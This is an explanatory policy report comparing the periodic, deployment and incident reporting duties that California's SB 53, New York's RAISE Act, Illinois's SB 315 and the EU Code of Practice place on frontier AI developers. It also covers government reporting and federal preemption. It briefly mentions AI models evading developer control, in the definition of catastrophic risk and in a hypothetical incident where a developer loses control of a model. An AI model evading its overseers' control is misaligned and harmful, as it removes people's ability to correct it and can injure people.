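# Recurring reporting duties for frontier AI developers and governments, and whether they improve accountability

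## How a periodic report is supposed to produce accountability

A recurring reporting duty is a legal obligation to publish or file a document at set intervals. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now place such duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some of these laws also require government bodies to report. The hope is that a company that must regularly explain how it handles a dangerous technology will handle it better, or will at least face someone who can object when it does not.

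### Models, frameworks and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators instead use the amount of computation that went into training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier obligations apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

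A safety framework (California's term is "frontier AI framework") is the developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer explains, for example, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The developer writes these rules itself, and the law then requires it to follow them.

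California defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition would exclude a thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion, as well as harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A developer can therefore report fully and honestly on catastrophic risk while leaving out most of the harm its models do.

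### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" for almost any admirable quality in an organisation. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the quality of behaving responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an organisation to account. A statute can create the mechanism directly, but it cannot guarantee the virtue.

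Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account and can respond in this way, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. This gives four steps: information, questioning, judgement and consequence. Other ways of counting the steps don't change the substance. Bovens counts three stages and says consequences may follow the last, while the more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* combines questioning and judgement and makes consequences the third step.

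Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He defines consequences broadly. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press the minister, and bad publicity may be painful enough by itself. The disagreement matters less for designing a reporting duty, because on either view a report alone does not produce accountability.

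Bovens also insists that an account must go to a specific forum, and that transparency, though useful as raw material, does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what it receives. In California, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This completes the information step, with a definite recipient. The office must set up a confidential channel for these summaries and restrict access to them, and it must review the incident reports that developers send. But *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's provision-by-provision analysis of the bill, lists no matching duty to review the summaries or ask about them. The office may well do both, but the accountability would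 then come from its decision to do so, not from the developer's filing.

### Four documents, two reporters, three readers

Reporting laws and the commentary on them tend to confuse several documents that serve different purposes. The easiest way to tell these documents apart is by what triggers each one.

| Document | Trigger | Direction | Nearest example in California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A planning cycle, usually of several years | Looks ahead | The safety framework does part of this work, though the developer must review it at least yearly |
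| Periodic report | A fixed date | Looks back | The internal-use summary |
| Deployment report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Describes the model at release | The transparency report |
| Incident report | A harmful or dangerous event | Looks back at that event | The report of a critical safety incident, normally due within 15 days of discovery |

The periodic report is by far the oldest of these. Bovens traces the practice to the English kings of the early twelfth century, who made their subjects answer to them through central audits and half-yearly accounts. Its distinctive advantage is that it falls due whether or not anything has happened. A developer that releases no model has no deployment report to file, and one that discovers no incident has no incident report to file, so outsiders can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer concealed it. When a periodic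 report is missing, anyone expecting it will notice. The corresponding weakness is that a report required even when there is little to say can become a ritual, with neither the writer nor the reader using its content.

A periodic report also needs earlier commitments to be measured against. If a developer has promised nothing definite in its framework, its later reports can describe a lot of activity without giving readers a way to judge whether it was enough.

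Developers report on their models and how they manage them, while governments report on what they have received and done about it. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give California's Legislature and Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. By the same date, and yearly after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Under these duties, the public body is the actor and the legislature is its forum.

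Periodic reports have three kinds of readers, with different powers to act on them. A regulator can receive confidential material and, where the law allows, demand more. A legislature can summon officials and change the law, though it will often see only aggregate information. The public sees what developers publish, after any redactions the law allows for trade secrets and security, and cannot compel an answer. Bovens doubts that reporting to the public amounts to full accountability, because it often comes without the power to judge and sanction.

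His own evidence is more encouraging than that suggests. Dutch and British school inspectors put their reports on individual schools online. There was little sign that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, apparently because the reports were published. An important difference is that inspectors wrote those reports, whereas AI developers write their own.

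### Why voluntary publication fell short

Developers were publishing safety documents before any of these laws existed. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature said that the major companies had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. The Assembly committee similarly complained that model cards, the documents developers usually issue with a new model, "vary widely in detail and depth", which can give the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. The committee also recalled that the tobacco industry concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for policy when the party that knows most about a risk also has the most to lose by describing it.

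The law had a more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, which the same senator introduced in 2024. It would have required independent audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of academics to advise on an alternative. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". They argued that developers understand their technology better than any official does, so the state should rely on them to describe their practices and ensure that someone independent can test those descriptions. They call transparency an instrumental goal that is "often insufficient" for accountability without separate means of verification.

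SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and the committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, despite a legislative finding that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, view the approach more favorably and say it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. They nonetheless conclude that California must strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment. Scott Singer was a lead writer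 of both this report and the 2025 report that advocated "trust but verify", so this conclusion is a concession from the idea's own advocates and deserves more weight than their praise.

As evidence of how poor voluntary disclosure was, Bommasani and colleagues used the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani helps to run. In the index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The May 2024 edition covered 14 developers, whose average score was 34% for training data and 15% for the effects of models once in use. They scored higher on disclosing risks (47%) than on disclosing what they had done to mitigate them (31%).

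*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, published in December 2025, reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 across 13 companies. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop from 58 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly; without them, the 2025 average is about 49. Better evidence of backsliding comes from companies that stopped disclosing what they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, which finished among the top three in 2025, disclosed figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024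 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, although seven of the nine companies scored in both years still took part.

The 2024 edition was more encouraging. The researchers asked companies to submit reports themselves for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Combining a request with a public ranking drew out this information, but the effect did not last. Wan and colleagues observe that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one. They do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque topics.

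This is a fair argument for requiring disclosure, but it does not show that current laws require the right disclosures. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of models after release. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and mostly does not cover these topics, so a developer could comply fully and barely raise its score.

### From the report to the later steps

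A law that requires a report secures the information step of accountability. Four choices in the design of the duty largely determine whether anyone then questions the reporting body, judges its conduct and imposes consequences.

The interval between reports affects accountability because a forum can usefully question a developer only while the answer still matters. A yearly report may arrive after the developer has replaced the model it describes, but very frequent reports take more work to write and read.

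Outsiders can judge whether a developer kept a promise only if the promise is specific. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" can always claim to have kept its word. If it promises a specific quantity or test by a specific date, and names the data that will show whether it delivered, outsiders can check.

Accountability also depends on who has to answer. Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell who did what, and the people responsible have often moved on before the results are known. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for their own part. Treating the company as a single actor saves the forum the difficult work of finding out who was responsible, but it also means that no particular person has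 to explain a bad report, which is why some reporting regimes require a named official.

The remaining choice is who checks the report. Without a check, the forum can judge only the developer's description of its conduct, and a developer that accurately reports poor practices may look worse than one that gives a flattering account of even poorer ones. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that makes one, but someone must first discover that the statement is false.

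## What developers must report, to whom and when

California, New York and Illinois based their laws on one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes. The three laws share definitions, thresholds and most of their wording, so a developer that complies with California's has done much of the work needed to comply with the other two. They differ mostly in dates, who receives the reports and who may change a schedule. The European Union has a separate law with a lower threshold.

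### California

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer reviews the framework and changes nothing, it need not publish anything or announce that the review took place.

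Outsiders learn something only when the developer makes a material modification, because it must then publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature did not define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put all of this in the system card it would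 have published anyway. The developer also sets out in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the third party receives it mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months, writing code or running experiments with it, without having to produce a transparency report. The internal-use summary is meant to cover this period. The developer must send it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. SB 53 gives the office no power to approve or refuse the schedule, although the Attorney General could presumably argue in court that a very long interval was unreasonable.

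The same sentence of the statute has a second loophole. The developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it made no assessment that quarter, it arguably has nothing to summarise, and the law does not clearly require it to say so. This weakens the main advantage of a fixed date, because an official who receives nothing cannot be sure that anything is missing. Cal OES could close the gap by asking developers to report when they have made no assessment. Its filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal and repeats the statutory schedule without adding calendar dates.

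A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency, so the developer may still have to send the office the 15-day report. It may amend that report if it learns more.

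A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It needs no prior approval, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The internal-use summaries and incident reports that it files are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them through public records requests.

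SB 53 also requires recurring reports inside the company. A large frontier developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. The developer must update each employee who raises a concern every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. These reports do not go to the state, but they make it harder for directors to claim later that they were never told. Illinois copied these requirements, but New York's Act has no equivalent.

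### New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Summaries differ on which models and companies it covers because the legislature rewrote it after passing it. For example, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* defines a frontier model in two alternative ways, apparently taken from the earlier version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

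The final text repeals and replaces the earlier article. It has a single test for a frontier model, and its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue are the same as California's.

New York also adopts California's yearly framework review, 30-day rule for modifications and transparency report. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework vague enough to satisfy California might therefore fall short in New York.

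The larger addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement must give the developer's trading names, addresses and three contacts, one of whom must be responsible for receiving government inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so it will usually have no owners to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the information materially changes.

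The disclosure statement describes the company and contains nothing about the safety of its models. The state will use it to identify which companies owe it reports and whom to call. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the codified text of these provisions. Developers file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office has opened a portal, and The Paypers reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register there by January 1. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

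New York keeps the three-month default for internal-use summaries, but a developer cannot change the schedule on its own. It must request a different one, and DIGIT must agree. The department's current guidance also sets a deadline, which the National Law Review gives as 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. The first quarter under the Act ends on March 31, 2027, so the first certain deadline is April 30. A careful developer would ask whether it also owes a summary by January 30 for the last quarter of 2026, which is less clear because the Act had not yet taken effect.

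DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly permits such sharing for incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. New York also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to summaries filed under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislature plainly meant the summaries to be secret, since the Act separately requires DIGIT to accept them confidentially and restrict access to them, but a lawyer seeking their release could cite the error.

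A developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it cannot delay the deadline by leaving an internal investigation open. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not specify whether a reasonable belief counts as discovery. Both states separately require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger.

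New York may also add to its reporting duties. The Act authorises DIGIT to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or the direct submission of safety frameworks, which developers currently only have to publish.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. The Act generally takes effect on January 1, 2027, but under the enacted text the duty to disclose safety practices in a framework starts a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives no later date for this duty, so a reader would expect the framework to be due when the Act takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* does warn that some obligations, including an independent audit, start a year later.

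| Duty in Illinois | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 |
| Transparency report, internal-use summary and incident report | No date of their own, so they start with the Act on January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later |

Because of this staggered start, a large frontier developer that releases a model during 2027 must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have one. The delay will make little difference to readers, because California's law already requires the same companies to publish a framework. However, the delay does postpone Illinois's own power to demand one.

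Developers send most filings to a single body, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must report incidents to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred. The disclosure statement covers much the same information as New York's, but developers must renew it every year. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would let researchers compare many of them without copying the contents by hand.

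The internal-use summary is again due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer specifies that schedule and communicates it in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to the updates, so a developer that wants to file less often than every three months should get the agency's agreement in writing.

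From 2028, each large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Among these companies, providers of models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the provider. A company may therefore have to submit safety reports under the Act even if its model is not a frontier model under any of the three states' laws.

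The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It leaves most of the timetable to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign avoids the Code's timetable but is still bound by the Act, and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting commitments.

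Under that chapter, a signatory must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months, starting when it places the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the framework. This goes further than the yearly review in the American laws, which covers the framework but does not expressly include whether the company followed it. Each update to the framework must include a changelog explaining how and why it was changed. The signatory must give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update.

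The Code's other main document is the Model Report, in which the signatory sets out its risk assessment for a particular model and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines that justification. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

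- nothing has changed in the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies or the tools and access it has;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as, or safer than, a model already assessed.

The state laws have no equivalent of the six-month update. An American transparency report describes a model at release, and the developer doesn't have to revise the report unless it substantially modifies the model, even if users later find dangerous ways to use it. However, the public sees less in Europe, where signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, while the American laws generally require publication.

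Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline.

### One developer's filings in 2027

A hypothetical company shows how these duties combine. It is a privately held developer with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 that trains models above the American threshold, uses them internally, sells them in all three states and the EU, and has signed the Code. It files internal-use summaries in California and Illinois on New York's dates, after notifying both states in writing and getting Illinois's agreement.

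The hypothetical developer releases a new flagship model on June 15, 2027, and adopts a material change to its safety framework on September 1. On the morning of November 8, it discovers that it lost control of a model and that somebody was seriously hurt, though no further danger remains.

| Date in 2027 | Filing | Recipient | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 1 | Disclosure statement, New York | DIGIT | Developer's name goes on a public list, without contact details |
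| By January 1 | Disclosure statement, Illinois | Illinois emergency agency | As in New York |
| By January 1 | Safety framework meeting New York's wording | Developer's own website | Public, with redactions |
| January 30 | Internal-use summary for the last quarter of 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services; possibly DIGIT | Confidential |
| April 30 | Internal-use summary for January to March | California, New York and Illinois, separately | Confidential |
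| June 15 | Transparency report on the new model | Developer's own website | Public, with redactions |
| June 15 | Model Report on the new model | EU AI Office | Confidential |
| July 30 | Internal-use summary for April to June | California, New York and Illinois, separately | Confidential |
| September 8 | Updated framework with changelog | EU AI Office | Unredacted copy, confidential |
| October 1 | Modified framework and justification | Developer's own website | Public, with redactions |
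| October 30 | Internal-use summary for July to September | California, New York and Illinois, separately | Confidential |
| November 11, morning | Critical safety incident report | DIGIT; Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | Confidential |
| November 23 | Critical safety incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential |
| November 23 | Initial serious incident report | EU AI Office | Confidential |
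| December 15 | Six-month update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU AI Office | Confidential |
| By the anniversary of the first filing | Renewed disclosure statement, Illinois | Illinois emergency agency | As in January |

The table has no row for the yearly framework reviews because, in the states, a review produces a document only when the developer changes something. The date of the Code's 12-month assessment depends on when the developer released its earlier models. The summary for the last quarter of 2027 is due in January 2028, shortly after Illinois's framework and audit duties begin.

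The developer files at least ten internal-use summaries during the year, but it can probably write one text each quarter and send it to all three states, because they describe the summary in almost identical words. Reporting the incident is harder because New York and Illinois will have their reports 12 days before California's is due. The developer will have to make the California report consistent with what it wrote in the first three days, or explain what it has since learned.

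The public can read only the framework, the modified framework and the transparency report, apart from the developer's name on two registers. After publishing its framework, a developer has to publish something new only if it decides to change the framework or release a model. In a year when it did neither, it would still send confidential summaries every quarter, but the public would see nothing new.

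### Whether federal law will replace the state duties

The federal government planned quarterly reporting before any state required it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the most powerful models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states later adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter of relevant training under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule, and the quarterly filings never began. Recurring reports become more useful as they accumulate and readers can compare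 them, so an order that the next president can cancel is a poor basis for requiring them.

Since then, the main federal question has been pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force devoted solely to contesting state AI laws. Under the same order, states lose access to part of a federal broadband fund if their AI laws are "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out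 that none of these measures is a statute.

This pressure has so far had more visible effects in state legislatures than in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill from Republican Representative Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Neither case affects the duties already enacted in California, New York and Illinois.

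Congress could override those duties but has so far declined to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published in June 2026, describes a draft with a shorter pause from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court against state measures generally.

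Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It applies to developers training models above 10^26 operations. One clause would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on these companies for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. On November 19, however, Trahan released an outline that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

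Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes either, and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which makes a floor more likely when the new Congress meets in January. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

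A federal floor would give developers less relief than the industry wants. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, for instance, it would override California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois, so developers subject to those laws would still have several deadlines to meet. Comparing laws would be harder if the federal one required more detailed reports than New York's but less often, because somebody would have to decide which was more protective.

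At a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

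California, New York and Illinois have already provided for a possible federal reporting system. In California and New York, the responsible office can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and developers can then comply by meeting the federal standard. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive theirs. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal standard could count as compliance with the state's whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

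## What governments must publish, and whether anyone uses it

Public bodies must also report on AI, usually to a legislature. California's first reports are due in January 2027 and New York's will come later, so nobody yet knows whether legislators will use them. The best indication comes from a much older US scheme that has required nearly every federal agency since the 1990s to publish its goals and report each year on how far it met them. Researchers have repeatedly studied what managers and legislators did with the results.

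### Governments' own reports on AI

California's law creates three yearly reports, and New York's creates one.

| Report | Written by | Goes to | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, California | Legislature and Governor | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblowers' reports from developers' employees | Attorney General, California | Legislature and Governor | January 1, 2027 |
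| Whether to update the law's definitions | Department of Technology, California | Legislature | January 1, 2027 |
| AI safety and large frontier developers | DIGIT, New York | The public | Apparently 2028 |

The yearly incident report will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its preceding report, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from members of the public, so the yearly report will omit any public reports the office does not review.

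The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. So few companies train models above the threshold that even a short description of an incident could identify the company responsible. A cautious official might therefore publish little more than a total. But each incident report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. From these reports, the office could at least tell legislators how many incidents of each kind occurred and how many involved internal use.

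None of the three reports covers the quarterly internal-use summaries that developers file, so legislators could read the incident report every January without learning how many summaries had arrived or whether a developer had stopped sending them. The summaries are confidential, but the statute does not appear to stop the office from disclosing how many it receives. The office and the Attorney General may also send individual incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature. A committee that wants more detail than the yearly totals can ask for these, though the statute does not require either office to agree.

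The Department of Technology's report is the most clearly connected to a decision, because it recommends changes to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can change these definitions. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General update them by regulation. The Legislature does not have to respond to the recommendations, whereas the UK's Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond to their independent adviser's progress reports.

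California makes it easy to see whether a report is late. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* is an entry in an online tracker of reports that agencies owe. It lists a due date for the incident report every January until at least 2038, with columns for the filing date and a link to the document. The tracker has similar entries for the Attorney General's and the Department of Technology's reports. The statute requires the incident report "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean at any time that year, but the tracker lists January 1 as the deadline.

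New York's timetable is less certain. Government Technology reports that the new office will assess large frontier developers and issue reports annually. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the start date as 2028. That is plausible because the Act takes effect only in 2027, but the date is worth checking against the statute before relying on it.

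National governments mostly have to publish strategies and reviews. In the United States, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required an interagency committee to produce a strategic plan for AI within two years and update it at least every three years. The government published the plan in May 2023, nearly five months late. Federal agencies must also publish an inventory each year of how they use AI, and in 2025 the White House told the largest agencies to publish AI strategies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the science ministry to draw up a basic plan every three years. The European Commission must evaluate the whole AI Act and report to the European Parliament and the Council by August 2029, then every four years.

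A strategy helps hold a government to account only if somebody later reports whether the government carried it out. In 1993, the US Congress tried to link strategies to such reports across the federal government.

### How the Results Act works

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) requires federal agencies to state their goals and measure whether they met them. Congress hoped managers would use the information to run programs better and legislators would use it to decide what to fund. Congress substantially revised these requirements in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010.

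The 1993 Act mainly required documents, while the 2010 revision added regular meetings and a short list of priorities. The table combines the accounts in *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?* (Moynihan and Lavertu, 2012) and *Government Performance Management* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

| Requirement | Interval | Introduced |
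|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Every three to five years under the original Act | 1993 |
| Performance plan | Yearly | 1993 |
| Performance report | Yearly | 1993 |
| Agency priority goals | Every two years | 2010 |
| Cross-agency priority goals | At least every four years | 2010 |
| Meetings to review progress on priority goals | At least quarterly | 2010 |
| Public updates on priority goals | Quarterly | 2010 |

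Suppose a workplace-safety agency wants to reduce fatal accidents. It states that aim in its strategic plan, sets a target for the coming year in its performance plan, perhaps a 5% fall, and compares the actual figure with the target in its performance report. If it makes this a priority goal, its leaders must meet every quarter to review the latest figures and decide how to respond. Under the 2010 revision, each goal also has a named official responsible for progress.

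The Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that prepares the president's budget, runs the scheme. Between the two Acts, it also ran its own, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). From 2003 to 2008, its staff carried out 1,015 assessments, grading federal programs on their purpose, planning, management and results. The office used the grades in preparing the president's budget proposals. PART is a useful comparison for researchers because the agencies reported to an office that had a say over their money.

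### Whether managers used the information

*Requiring Bureaucracies to Perform* (Lynn, 1998) found that the 1993 Act seemed mainly to make administrators pay more attention to procedure and to give legislators and their staff more opportunities to micromanage. The paper covers only the Act's first few years, before agencies had written the fiscal 1999 reports that researchers later scored, so it could not assess what managers would do with several years of results.

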